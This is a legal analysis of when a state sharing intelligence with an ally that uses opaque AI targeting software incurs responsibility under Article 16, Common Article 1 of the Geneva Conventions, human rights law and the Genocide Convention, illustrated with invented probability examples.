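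State A also need not believe that the strike is illegal. Milanovic and Moynihan both accept that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. If State A's officials know that a strike will kill 15 civilians and one courier, they know the circumstances that make it disproportionate, even if their lawyers have advised that it is lawful. The point is not wholly settled. One member of the commission said during the drafting that the state must know of the act's wrongfulness as well as its circumstances, and Moynihan warns that facts and law can be hard to separate where the partner's obligations are unclear. But if State A had to believe that a strike was unlawful, a government could protect itself by asking for a favourable legal opinion.

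### Whose knowledge counts as the state's

A state knows things only through the people who act for it, whatever their rank. State A can therefore have the necessary knowledge if a junior intelligence officer has it, even if the minister does not. A court can find that State A knew without naming the officer, as long as the evidence shows that someone in the relevant role must have known.

Whether a state knew is harder to determine when one office has the knowledge and another shares the data. Suppose an attaché at State A's embassy learns that State B bombs family homes as a matter of policy, and reports this to the foreign ministry. The signals agency that sends the locations never sees the report. Moynihan writes that a state is treated as knowing what is known by any person whose acts are legally attributable to it, which seems to include the attaché. Milanovic looks mainly to the people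 who decide on the sharing or carry it out, and the commentary similarly refers to the organ "providing aid or assistance". On that view, State A might not have known about the policy.

Some American courts deal with a similar problem in companies by adding together what different employees know. Milanovic resists doing this for states, because assessing a partner requires someone to put the facts together and form a judgement. If nobody did so, the state was at most negligent. This view fits the commentary better, but it favours governments whose agencies do not share information. State A was probably wilfully blind if it deliberately kept the attaché's report from the signals agency, but Article 16 probably does not apply if the report went astray.

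Judges would normally have to infer what State A's officials knew. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania "must have known" about mines in its waters, because it watched those waters so closely that it could hardly have missed the minelaying. The same reasoning could apply to an agency that had liaison officers in State B's headquarters throughout a campaign. Judges would also have to ignore what became clear only after the strike, and work without much of the secret intelligence the officials had at the time.

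State A's responsibility for a continuing feed depends on what it knew when it sent each location. If it learns of State B's policy only in June, it is not responsible for the locations it sent in May. Moynihan adds that a state does not admit its earlier help was wrongful by ceasing to share, since it may have stopped because it learned something new. One participant at Nottingham said that a military ally with actual knowledge of a recipient's wrongful act would stop sharing that intelligence.

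## How opaque AI changes what the contributing state knows

State A may not know how State B turns a phone's location into a target, and AI can deepen that ignorance and make it easier to defend. No court has ruled on whether an ally's opaque AI changes what a contributing state must know under Article 16. There is little precedent even without AI. At a University of Nottingham workshop in 2018, one participant argued that no case had held a state responsible for complicity in a wrongful act. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the International Criminal Court's proceedings against the two Israeli leaders could let it examine war crimes involving AI, subject to many "ifs". Such a trial would concern individual guilt, so it would help with Article 16 only by analogy.

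### What each kind of opacity hides

People call a targeting system opaque for three reasons: nobody can trace the model's reasoning, State B keeps the system secret, or the data has been pooled so that nobody can tell the sources apart. A single system can have all three problems, but each keeps State A from knowing something different.

Machine learning can make an AI system's reasoning untraceable because engineers train the model on examples instead of writing its rules. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2023) describes the resulting "black box" problem, where neither developers nor users can explain a result. One of its examples is a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A targeting model might similarly learn that phones switched off at night belong to fighters, and so propose a day-shift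 nurse as a target. State A could know everything State B knows and still not foresee that mistake. It would not know whether a particular proposal will be wrong, or why, but it could still know how often proposals are wrong, because engineers can count mistakes they cannot explain.

Secrecy hides facts that State B knows. State B may know that its software links one phone in ten to the wrong person, that officers spend 20 seconds on each proposal, and that its rules tolerate 15 civilian deaths, without telling State A. State A then lacks knowledge of the circumstances that make the strikes unlawful. This can happen even if the software is a simple checklist that any analyst would understand. Some of the information may also be held outside State B's government. According to SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), armed forces without enough technical expertise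 may rely on suppliers' advice while they use a system.

When State A's data is pooled with other sources, State A may know all about State B's unlawful attacks without knowing whether its own data contributed to any of them. If State A shares a target's coordinates, a partner intent on an unlawful strike will almost certainly use them. As Milanovic notes, the contributing state can then concentrate on what its partner intends. But if State A shares a million call records that are pooled with 178 other sources, it may be sure of its partner's intentions and still not know whether any of the records will contribute to an attack. If nobody kept source tags, State B may not know either.

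### Whether opacity defeats knowledge

State A's most natural defence is that nobody could have foreseen the strike. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, explain that opaque models reduce foreseeability (how well people can predict what a system will do) and explainability (how well they can account for what it did). They expect armed forces to use such models more, because the forces want AI for complex tasks in changing surroundings, which pushes designers towards less transparent methods. If State B's own engineers could not predict that the model would pick the nurse, an analyst in State A surely could not.

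Criminal law offers some support for this defence. Coco (2026) notes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the International Criminal Court has generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome. That certainty may be hard to reach when a system departs from its expected behaviour.

But the defence is weaker than it seems, because State A needs to know only what kind of wrong its help will serve, not which strike will commit it. State A can know that State B's software often marks civilians as fighters, and that State B attacks them without further checks, even if no one can predict whom the software will mark next. Coco reports a similar suggestion about the users of AI systems, that the law should assess their knowledge by the effects they expect in a specific setting and not by how well they understand the technology.

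Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI could itself violate IHL, because people who can neither predict nor explain a system cannot meet several of the law's requirements. If they are right, and State A knows that State B relies on such a system, then State A already knows one circumstance that may make State B's strikes unlawful. Their conclusion does not transfer easily to decision-support software, because they write mainly about physical weapon systems and set aside digital tools that support tactical decisions. An officer who receives a proposal from an opaque model can still verify the target with a drone or an informer. With such software, State A would therefore have to know both that the model is opaque and that State B's officers skip that verification.

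The defence is strongest when the software fails in a new way. Suppose State B's software has performed well for two years and its officers check every proposal, but then an overnight update causes the software to misclassify wedding parties as gatherings of fighters. State A would not have known about the fault on the first day, and could not have discovered it by asking more questions the week before.

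### Whether a known pattern is enough

Critics of State A can argue that the model's internal workings don't matter, because State A can judge State B by its strikes. Boutin applies Article 16 this way to a state that gives its partner AI-generated lists of potential targets that still need checking. If the partner attacks without adequate human approval, the assisting state becomes responsible once it becomes aware of this, "for instance due to recurrent targeting mistakes". In another of Boutin's examples, coalition members let a partner keep using a system with biased results after learning how badly it performs.

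Milanovic reaches much the same view without discussing AI. He thinks a partner's past behaviour in similar circumstances is probably the best evidence of what it will do next, and that a state can predict this more reliably in a lasting relationship than in a single exchange. Neither author requires the assisting state to understand why the mistakes keep happening.

Software can change much faster than an army. Milanovic accepts that a past pattern may mislead when a state's leadership changes, and a new model could have the same effect. State A may learn little about the model State B uses in July from the mistakes of the one State B used in January. But this matters only if the model caused the pattern. If the cause was a rule that let officers approve a strike in 20 seconds, replacing the model would not remove it.

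A pattern of mistakes is not necessarily a pattern of violations, since a mistake made after careful checks can be lawful. Repetition makes a violation more likely, because a check that has failed nine times in the same way is no longer reasonable to rely on. An ally that saw those nine failures will find it hard to claim that the tenth was unexpected.

The argument is weakest when the data goes into a pooled database. A pattern of unlawful strikes is evidence of what State B does, but it does not establish that State A's records contributed. State A might still be practically certain that they did, for instance if it is the only ally that intercepts phones in the region and nearly all of State B's targets there come from phone data. If State A knows that its data is being used and that the pattern has a continuing cause, its ignorance of the model should not protect it.

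### Whether failing to ask is wilful blindness

Article 16 places no general duty to investigate on State A, even if State A knows that State B's system is error-prone and never asks how State B deals with the errors. Boutin writes that a state acquiring military AI must diligently seek information from its supplier and test the system, however complex or secret the technology, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. That duty falls on State B as the buyer, but it indirectly helps critics who accuse State A of wilful blindness. If State B did the testing the law requires, the answers to many of the questions State A could have asked already exist.

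State A has a good reply, because Milanovic's test covers only information that would have made its officials practically certain. If State A had asked why the model chose a particular house, no one could have told it, and if it had asked about a secret system, State B might have refused to answer. Every source of intelligence makes errors, including informers and analysts, so knowing that a system is error-prone is not the same as suspecting that it leads to unlawful strikes.

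The outcome should therefore depend on which question State A avoided. Someone in State B could probably say how many targets were wrong, whether officers must consult a second source, how many proposals they reject, and whether engineers fixed the fault behind the last incident. State A may be wilfully blind if it declines to read a review of these points because it expects bad news, but it is only careless if it never thought to ask for one. If State A asked and State B refused to answer, State A did not avoid the question, although a refusal to discuss a specific and credible allegation is a reason to suspect that the allegation is true.

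In a 2019 case about arms exports, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that a minister had acted irrationally by not trying to determine whether earlier Saudi strikes in Yemen had broken IHL. The court accepted that the government might be unable to reach a confident answer on every incident, but held that "at least the attempt had to be made". The judgment concerned English public law, not Article 16, but Milanovic sees no reason of principle to assess the risks of sharing intelligence differently from those of selling weapons. A contributing state that refused to examine known incidents because software was involved would be acting much as the minister did.

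### A thousand shared items

State A's knowledge can look very different depending on whether a court considers one item or the whole sharing programme. The figures in the following example are invented.

State A shares 1,000 phone locations in a year. On average, 40 of them each contribute to a different strike. In four of those 40 strikes, State B's software has linked the phone to the wrong person. State B's officers could feasibly have caught two of the four mistakes, so those two strikes are unlawful. Each shared location therefore has a 0.2 per cent chance of contributing to an unlawful strike.

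If the chances are independent, the probability that none of the 1,000 locations contributes to an unlawful strike is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 14 per cent. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86 per cent.

Article 16 refers to "the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act", which seems to favour assessing State A's knowledge separately for each item it shares. But governments often decide on a whole feed rather than each item in it, and the feed itself can be the assistance. This fits Milanovic's view that general support for a war effort can also count as assistance. The most sensible approach is to assess State A's knowledge in relation to the decision it made. If an analyst answers a request for one location, that means what State A knew about the request, and if a minister approves an automatic feed for a year, it means what State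 A knew about how State B would use the feed.

A problem with looking at the whole programme, however, is that State A would pass from suspicion to practical certainty simply by sending more data, even if its partner was no more careless than before. If nothing else changed, sharing about 1,500 locations would raise the probability of at least one unlawful strike to 95 per cent, and sharing about 2,300 would raise it to 99 per cent. A court that relied on this probability alone would treat large contributors to careful partners more harshly than small contributors to reckless ones.

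The proportion of strikes that are unlawful is a better guide. In the example, two of the 40 strikes are unlawful, or 5 per cent, which might reflect the failures of a force that generally tries to obey the law. If 20 of the 40 were unlawful, State A could hardly say that it was supporting a lawful campaign with occasional lapses. Article 16 sets no fixed percentage, and the reason for the unlawful strikes matters as well as their number. Whichever approach a court took, State A would be responsible only for the locations that contributed to unlawful strikes, about two of the 1,000 in the example.

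The example also shows why State A cannot predict the number of violations from a published accuracy figure. The software is wrong in 10 per cent of the strikes, but only half of those mistakes lead to a breach. If State B's officers began to catch four out of five of the preventable mistakes before attacking, the software would be no more accurate, but the chance of an unlawful strike per shared location would drop to 0.04 per cent, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 would drop to about 33 per cent. The calculation also leaves out strikes in which the software is right but the attack is still unlawful because it kills too many civilians.

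### When one flaw lies behind many errors

The 86 per cent figure holds only if the chances are independent, and in practice they probably are not. All 1,000 locations pass through the same software, and the same officers review the results under the same pressure. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors by autonomous weapons are likely to come from a series of linked human and machine faults. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can also distort human oversight of software that proposes targets.

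Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that State B's software has a flaw that makes it confuse family members who share a phone. If it has the flaw, each location from State A has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to an unlawful strike, and if it does not, the chance is zero. The average is still 0.2 per cent per location, but the risks are now linked because they all depend on whether the software has the flaw.

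| | Independent chances | One possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance per location | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average number of unlawful strikes per 1,000 locations | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one unlawful strike | 86% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one more in the next 1,000, after one has happened and nobody has fixed the cause | 86% | Over 99.9% |

With the shared flaw, the most likely result is no unlawful strikes, but if there are any, there will probably be about ten. This helps State A at the outset, because a 20 per cent risk is far from practical certainty. Once investigators trace an unlawful strike to the flaw, State A's position is much worse than it would be with independent errors, because it can be almost certain that sharing more locations will lead to more unlawful strikes until someone repairs the software.

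State A's lawyers should therefore care less about the number of incidents than about whether they have a common cause. A single death from a known and unrepaired fault may be stronger evidence of future harm than three deaths from unrelated mistakes. Similarly, under the European Union's guidance on arms exports, which Milanovic cites, isolated violations do not necessarily reveal a recipient's attitude to IHL, but a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern.

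### How knowledge builds up

State A can learn about a flaw gradually, even if no one explains the model to it. In the invented example, State A initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the software confuses relatives. A newspaper then reports several such cases. If the report is four times as likely to appear when the flaw exists as when it does not, State A's estimate should rise to 50 per cent. A liaison officer at State B's headquarters then describes two more cases. If this account is nine times as likely when the flaw exists, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. State B then shares a test result that is 11 times as likely when the flaw exists, which should raise the estimate to 99 per cent.

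A flawed system would almost certainly lead to at least one unlawful strike across 1,000 locations, so these percentages are also State A's chances of contributing to one. Article 16 probably would not apply to what State A shared after reading the newspaper, but could well apply to what it shared after the test. The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the liaison officer was only repeating the newspaper story, the officer's report should hardly have changed the estimate.

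Public reports are the easiest of these sources for victims to cite. Zigane (2026) argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that official reports, including the UN's, allowed American authorities to be aware of Israel's violations in Gaza, particularly those involving AI, and that the conditions of Article 16 seem to be met. One UN report she cites is dated 4 March 2024, a month before +972 Magazine published its interviews about Lavender, so it is better evidence that the United States knew of alleged violations than that it knew how Lavender worked. The first kind of knowledge matters more for Article 16, although the United States could still dispute the findings or deny that specific help contributed to specific strikes.

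State A can use test results to foresee failures before anyone dies. Coco describes an argument that a person has the necessary knowledge if they deploy an AI system outside the environment it was trained in, where it will predictably fail. If State A has seen tests showing that State B's software works only in cities, and then learns that State B is using it in villages, it can foresee errors there.

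Incident reviews are the best source on causes. The Pentagon reportedly found in its review of Minab that staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. An ally that learned of this finding would know of a weakness that could affect many other targets. Liaison officers can report on how people treat the software's proposals. An officer who watches colleagues approve 50 targets in an hour without opening the underlying intelligence learns more about State B's compliance than a description of the model would show.

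Britain's experience with detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggests how soon officials ought to notice a pattern of mistreatment. Milanovic draws on a 2018 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The CIA briefed senior British officials in September 2001, deployed officers reported individual cases of mistreatment in January 2002, and the press covered the subject that winter. The committee found it hard to understand how those at the top had failed to recognise the pattern by then, though it found no "smoking gun" showing that the agencies had ignored it as a matter of policy. It counted 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence after they knew or suspected mistreatment, or should have suspected it.

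Those warnings accumulated over about five months. At the pace of the 2026 Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, five months would cover some 50,000 targets. An ally whose reports take months to reach the responsible officials could therefore contribute to many strikes before those officials notice a pattern.

### What companies that supply targeting tools must know

Criminal lawyers are having a similar debate about the companies that build these systems. The International Criminal Court cannot try a company, but *Corporations face the rising tide of justice* points out that it can try executives. The difference between the Rome Statute's purpose test and customary law's knowledge test also matters for them. Opinio Juris' *Profiting from Atrocity* (2025) cites the Zyklon B case of 1946, in which a British military tribunal convicted industrialists who had supplied poison gas knowing that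 it would be used to kill people. Coco notes that the Rome Statute's rule on intentional contributions to a group's crimes could also cover a supplier that maintains an AI system for a client it knows to have criminal plans, but he warns that the complexity of AI makes knowledge hard to prove. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, see an "accountability chasm" and want courts to adapt the existing rules on accomplices and commanders instead of adopting strict liability, which requires no fault. A supplier may be in a better position than State A to notice a flaw, since, as SIPRI observes, many AI products need constant monitoring and updates while armed forces are using them, but it may know much less about whom the strikes kill. These cases are useful comparisons for Article 16, but they concern the punishment of individuals and cannot settle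 what a state must know.

### Judging in advance and afterwards

State A's officials must decide whether to share a location before they know what State B will do with it. A court or inquiry would judge them years later, knowing that the strike took place. Milanovic shows that this difference in perspective affects both what people can prove and which tests are useful.

A test based on purpose is of little use in advance, when officials have to work with probabilities. Under American intelligence doctrine, analysts should distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which reflects the quality of the information behind the estimate. In an example Milanovic quotes, two analysts both put the chance of an event at 75 per cent, but one gives a range of 55 to 95 per cent and the other a range of 65 to 85 per cent.

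Opacity should mainly affect how confident State A's analysts are in their estimate of the risk. If they know little about State B's software, they should give a wider range, not a lower estimate. A minister may otherwise read "low confidence" as "low risk" and approve the feed. Milanovic notes that political leaders often misunderstand how uncertain an assessment is, and he cites research suggesting that numbers convey uncertainty better than words do. A memo that put the risk of contributing to an unlawful strike at "between 40 and 95 per cent, because State B will not share its test results" would at least show the minister how much State A doesn't know. The memo would also be damaging to State A if it went ahead without trying to find out more.

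Afterwards, State B's system logs might contain information that was unavailable beforehand, such as the score the software gave the house and how long the officer looked at the proposal. Engineers could also rerun the same version without the location from State A to see whether it still proposed the house. This test could reveal State A's contribution even when the data came from a large pool and nobody could explain the model's reasoning.

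The logs would be much weaker evidence of what State A knew, because they record how State B's system behaved, not what State A's officials believed. Suppose they show that an update on 3 May introduced the fault, and that State A sent the location on 4 May. Unless someone had told State A about the fault, the logs would help its defence. If they also show that State A's liaison officer opened a report on the fault on 5 May, they would count against State A for locations it sent after that.

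Milanovic points out that reviewers have hindsight the original officials lacked, but may not see the secret assessments those officials had. After a disaster, a warning about the software may look obvious, even if State A received it among 500 others that came to nothing. Milanovic thinks reviewers may owe some, but not unlimited, deference to officials who weighed the risks and safeguards at the time.

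Claimants do not usually have to meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court can draw inferences and even reverse the burden of proof. These powers matter a great deal when State B holds the logs and State A holds the assessments. If State B had sent State A monthly reports of the same error for half a year, and State A would not disclose what it did with them, a court could reasonably infer that State A's officials had read them. The opacity of State B's model would not be enough by itself to infer knowledge.

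## Stricter duties under humanitarian and human rights law

Suppose a newspaper has reported several cases in which State B's software confused relatives who share a phone. State A knows only that the system has a poor record, and it thinks there is an even chance that the software makes this mistake. If State A sends phone locations at this stage, Article 16 probably does not make it responsible, because an even chance falls well short of practical certainty. Humanitarian law and human rights law may do so, since some of their rules depend on risk or on what a state ought to have known.

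Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, a more specific rule prevails over the general one, so a treaty that protects lives can set a lower threshold than Article 16, which also has to cover breaches of trade treaties. But the treaties rarely state that threshold, and Milanovic considers state practice too thin and inconsistent to establish it. He presents his own proposals as an argument about how the rules should work.

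### The duty not to assist breaches of humanitarian law

All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 open with the same article, known as Common Article 1, under which states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions "in all circumstances". Every state is a party. Many lawyers read these words as giving states two duties concerning other countries' wars: a negative duty not to encourage or assist violations, and a much more controversial positive duty to prevent and stop them.

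The negative duty has wide support. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States must not encourage the contras to violate the Conventions' minimum rules for civil wars. The European Union's guidance on arms exports accepts a duty not to assist violations. Even Frits Kalshoven, who wrote the classic sceptical account of Common Article 1, had fewer doubts about a duty of restraint. But some government lawyers disagree. Milanovic notes that Verity Robson, a British legal counsellor in Geneva who wrote *Ensuring Respect for the Geneva Conventions* (2020), has argued that Article 16 is the only relevant rule on complicity. If she is right, State A faces little risk of responsibility under Common Article 1.

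The negative duty is wider than Article 16 because it covers help to armed groups as well as states, and encouragement as well as practical help. The encouragement in the Nicaragua case was a CIA manual on psychological operations. The court thought it relevant whether violations were "likely or foreseeable" when the United States supplied it, which sounds like a risk test. But Nicaragua had not asked the court whether the weapons, money and intelligence that the contras received also breached humanitarian law, so the judgment does not settle which test applies to sharing data.

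Applying Common Article 1 to air strikes is also complicated because the 1949 Conventions mainly protect people such as prisoners, the wounded and civilians under occupation, while most rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I and customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose commentaries on the Conventions are the best known, reads the article as covering all of IHL. The Protocol repeats the duty for its own parties, but the United States is not one of them, so a claim against it would have to rely on the ICRC's reading or on customary law.

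### How likely a breach must be

The ICRC has described the threshold for the negative duty in different ways. Hill-Cawthorne (2021), in *GCIII Commentary*, quotes the ICRC's 2020 commentary, under which states may not give support "in the knowledge that such support will be used to commit violations". He doubts that this threshold differs much from Article 16's, since near-certain knowledge would probably count as intent there too. According to the ILA Reporter, an Australian international law blog, the ICRC says a state must opt out of a multinational operation if it expects, "based on facts or knowledge of past patterns", that the operation may violate the Conventions. For arms transfers, the ICRC tells states to refrain if there is "a substantial or clear risk" of violations.

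State A would pass the first of these tests, because it does not know that State B will misuse its data. It might well fail the other two, because State B's poor record is a past pattern and an even chance of contributing to an unlawful strike is surely a substantial risk.

Milanovic would vary the threshold with the seriousness of the breach. If an ally might deny prisoners of war their right to play sports, he considers the Article 16 standard adequate. If it might attack civilians, he would hold the assisting state responsible for knowingly taking that risk, if the attack then happens and the help contributes to it. His main reason is the importance of the interests such an attack harms. He also observes that states helping a partner in war are rarely certain what it will do, but often see a risk.

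He rejects a test of mere possibility because almost any help can be misused, and a test of very high likelihood because it would amount to practical certainty. That leaves either a "real" or "substantial" risk, which can be below 50 per cent, or a requirement that misuse be more likely than not. He thinks states could hardly object to responsibility when misuse is likely, and that a somewhat lower risk would probably be enough.

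In the earlier example, State A's estimate of the chance that the software had the flaw rose from 20 per cent to 50 per cent after the newspaper report, and eventually to 99 per cent. A "more likely than not" test would be met just above 50 per cent. A "real risk" test would probably be met at 50 per cent and perhaps at 20 per cent. Under Article 16, State A might not be responsible until the estimate was close to 99 per cent.

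These figures are for a feed of 1,000 locations. At the 50 per cent stage, the chance that any one location will contribute to an unlawful strike is only about 0.5 per cent, which is unlikely to count as a substantial risk. But for the whole feed, even the careful partner in the earlier example, whose strikes were unlawful 5 per cent of the time, had an 86 per cent chance of carrying out at least one unlawful strike per 1,000 locations. A risk test based on that figure alone would forbid most large feeds. A more workable test would be whether State A sees a substantial risk that a particular fault or practice is causing unlawful strikes and keeps sharing without doing anything about it.

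It is also unclear which breaches are serious enough for the lower threshold. Milanovic leaves the category open but gives unlawful killing as an example, so the category should include a strike that kills a family because officers skipped a feasible check. A careless strike on an empty warehouse might not qualify.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which had 110 parties by July 2021, is the best evidence that states can accept a risk test. Article 6 bans a transfer if the exporter knows the weapons would be used for war crimes. Under Article 7, the exporter must also refuse if there is an "overriding risk" of serious violations. During the negotiations, the United States proposed banning only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" international crimes. Mexico replied that no government would admit to such a purpose, and the final text refers to knowledge instead.

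An exporter can breach the treaty even if nobody fires the weapons. The treaty does not apply to intelligence, but Milanovic uses it as an analogy, arguing that a phone location can contribute as much to an unlawful strike as a bomb does. The obvious objection is that governments negotiated a risk test for weapons but have never agreed to one for intelligence.

### The claimed duty to prevent breaches

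On the ICRC's reading, states must also do everything reasonably in their power to prevent and end violations by others. A state that makes this effort meets the duty even if it fails to stop the violations. How much a state must do depends on what it knows and how much influence it has, so a close intelligence partner would have to do more than a distant neutral state.

The positive duty would cover omissions, which Article 16 probably does not. In an earlier example, State A reported a building as a military headquarters and later discovered it was a clinic. If State A could easily warn State B but does not, it may breach the positive duty even though it sends no new data.

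The duty arises when a violation is foreseeable. EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* explains that, under the ICRC's latest commentary, constructive knowledge (what a state should have known) is relevant as well as actual knowledge. States should also meaningfully assess the risks before providing weapons, training or intelligence. If State A had read about the confused relatives, it would be expected to ask State B about the fault and press for a repair. If that failed, it could limit or suspend the feed.

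The United States rejects at least the broad form of this reading. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said the country did not share the "expansive interpretation" under which it must take such steps towards every state and armed group at war. Another critic, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that the original ICRC commentary said only that states "should" bring a violator back to respect for the law, and that the commentary was its editors' private work. The narrowest view limits "ensure respect" to a state's own forces, its population and others under its control.

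American officials have not always taken that view. Writing in Just Security, a former Pentagon lawyer describes a reply from the early 1970s in which the United States told the ICRC that parties had a duty to use their "moral suasion and influence" on states at war. In 1990 the United States voted for a Security Council resolution that called on the parties to ensure Israel's respect for the Fourth Convention. The lawyer had thought the ICRC's reading unsupportable, but says the reply gives him pause. He suggests that the statements may be compatible if Egan was rejecting only the most demanding version of the duty.

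The legal dispute is partly about how much weight the practice of most states should carry when a few disagree. Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*, finds the article's text inconclusive but says later state practice overwhelmingly supports duties towards other countries' conflicts. Under the usual rules of treaty interpretation, later practice carries full weight only if it shows that the parties agree, and some clearly do not. The International Law Commission would therefore give the majority's practice less weight. Hill-Cawthorne argues that a few dissenters should not reduce its weight. If he is wrong, the positive duty has a much weaker basis than its supporters assume.

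### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids states to arbitrarily deprive anyone of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted this article in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*, which is influential but does not bind states.

According to the committee, the right to life continues to apply in war. Killing that complies with IHL is generally not arbitrary, but attacks that fail to respect precautions or proportionality violate the right. If State B struck a family and a feasible check would have prevented the strike, it would therefore breach both IHL and human rights law. The committee adds that a state which commits aggression violates the right to life whenever its aggression kills people. If State B's war is an act of aggression, even a killing that IHL permits could violate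 that right.

Human rights law has no fully developed rule on helping another state violate human rights. The closest cases come from the European Court of Human Rights, which held Macedonia, Poland, Lithuania and Romania responsible for their part in the CIA's secret detention and torture of terrorism suspects, citing their "acquiescence or connivance". Milanovic thinks complicity best explains these judgments, though the court sometimes wrote as if the American agents' conduct were the host states' own, or as if the hosts had merely failed to prevent it.

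### Victims outside the contributing state's jurisdiction

In those cases, the victims were on the assisting state's territory. State A's data is used to kill people thousands of kilometres away, and most human rights treaties protect only people within a state's jurisdiction. Outside a state's own territory, jurisdiction has usually meant people in territory the state controls or people in its agents' power, such as detainees. State A has no such control over the house or the family in it.

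The European Court long took a narrow view of jurisdiction. In 2001 it held that people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction, and in 2021 it excluded the active fighting between Russia and Georgia. On that approach, a state that only told another where to strike would hardly have jurisdiction over the victims. In July 2025 the court took a broader view in a case about Russia's attacks in Ukraine, but that case did not concern intelligence supplied to an ally. A 1995 decision is closer to State A's position. The former European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint about Italian landmines sold to Iraq because the sale was too remote from the applicant's injury.

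The Human Rights Committee applies a wider test, based on whether a state has power over a person's enjoyment of the right to life. This covers people abroad whose lives the state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably goes beyond the usual requirement of power over the person.

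State B's attack clearly affects the family directly. Whether State A's message does is less clear, because the message passes through State B's software and officer before the missile is fired. A live phone location that State B uses within minutes has a fairly direct effect, but labelled images that State A supplied three years earlier to train a recognition model probably do not. Foreseeability depends on the fault in the software. State A could foresee that the software would confuse relatives once it had read about similar cases, but it could not foresee an error that first appeared after an overnight update.

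Milanovic thinks the committee meant to include assistance, because it wrote in its next sentence that states must not aid or assist activities that violate the right to life. But that sentence refers to obligations "under international law", and its footnote cites Article 16 and the Bosnian Genocide judgment, so the committee may only have been restating the general rule. In a 2009 case against Romania, the committee also used a much stricter word than "direct", requiring the violation abroad to be a "necessary and foreseeable consequence" of the state's conduct, judged on what the state knew at the time.

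Milanovic would go further than the committee and drop the territorial limit for negative duties, because a government can always refrain from helping to kill people in a foreign war zone, even if it can't protect everyone there. Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 2020, when it held that German intelligence officers must respect foreigners' privacy rights abroad. But the court was interpreting the German constitution, which lacks the kind of jurisdiction clause found in many human rights treaties.

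Governments have been reluctant to accept this. In 2004 British agencies shared intelligence that led to the arrest of Abdel Hakim Belhaj, a Libyan dissident. American authorities then took him to Libya, where he and his pregnant wife were detained and tortured. Britain apologised in 2018 and said it "should have done more to reduce the risk". It did not admit legal liability or accept that human rights treaties had protected the couple outside its territory.

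### The argument for a standard close to recklessness

If the victims are within State A's jurisdiction, the remaining issue is what State A had to know. Milanovic proposes that a state should be responsible for assisting a violation of the right to life if it knew of a real risk that its partner would use the help to commit the violation, and the partner then did so. This standard is close to recklessness, which in criminal law means consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

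He relies on the rule that a state may not send a person to a country where they face a real risk of death or torture. States have accepted a risk test for these removals, and they can breach the rule even if the person comes to no harm. On this argument, it would be strange to require near-certainty from a state whose help has contributed to a death. But in the typical removal case the sending state holds the person, so its officials know whose life they are risking and can examine that person's situation. State A may know only that its feed endangers some unidentified families.

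Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, went further, arguing that it should be enough that the state ought to have known of the risk. In 2020, a New Zealand inquiry into a military raid in Afghanistan tentatively agreed, which is notable because New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Under that test, State A could be responsible even if none of its officials had read the newspaper report, as long as a competent agency would have. Milanovic prefers to require actual awareness of the risk, mainly to keep the rule from covering too much.

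### The duty to prevent genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its parties to prevent genocide as well as punish it. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. Those means depend on its capacity to influence those who might commit genocide, which depends partly on its political links with them and its distance from the events.

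A major intelligence partner would often have a great deal of influence over the state it supplies, and better information than most governments. It could not defend inaction by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. However, it would breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide took place. The International Court of Justice also awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it had not been shown that Serbia could have averted the Srebrenica massacre.

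State B's poor record would not by itself trigger this duty, because software that confuses relatives is not evidence of intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. State A's position would be very different if State B's leaders were also calling for the group's destruction and their forces had stopped checking whether targets were civilians.

### Helping to maintain a serious breach

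Article 41 of the ILC Articles applies after a serious breach of a peremptory norm. States must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, and must neither recognise the resulting situation as lawful nor help to maintain it. Unlike Article 16, Article 41 does not expressly require that a state know of the breach for its help to be unlawful.

For example, State B might invade a neighbouring country, annex a province and use phone locations from State A to find people who resist its rule. Even if every arrest or strike were otherwise lawful, the data would help State B keep territory it had no right to hold. The International Court of Justice applied a similar rule in 2004, when it advised that states must not help maintain the situation created by Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank.

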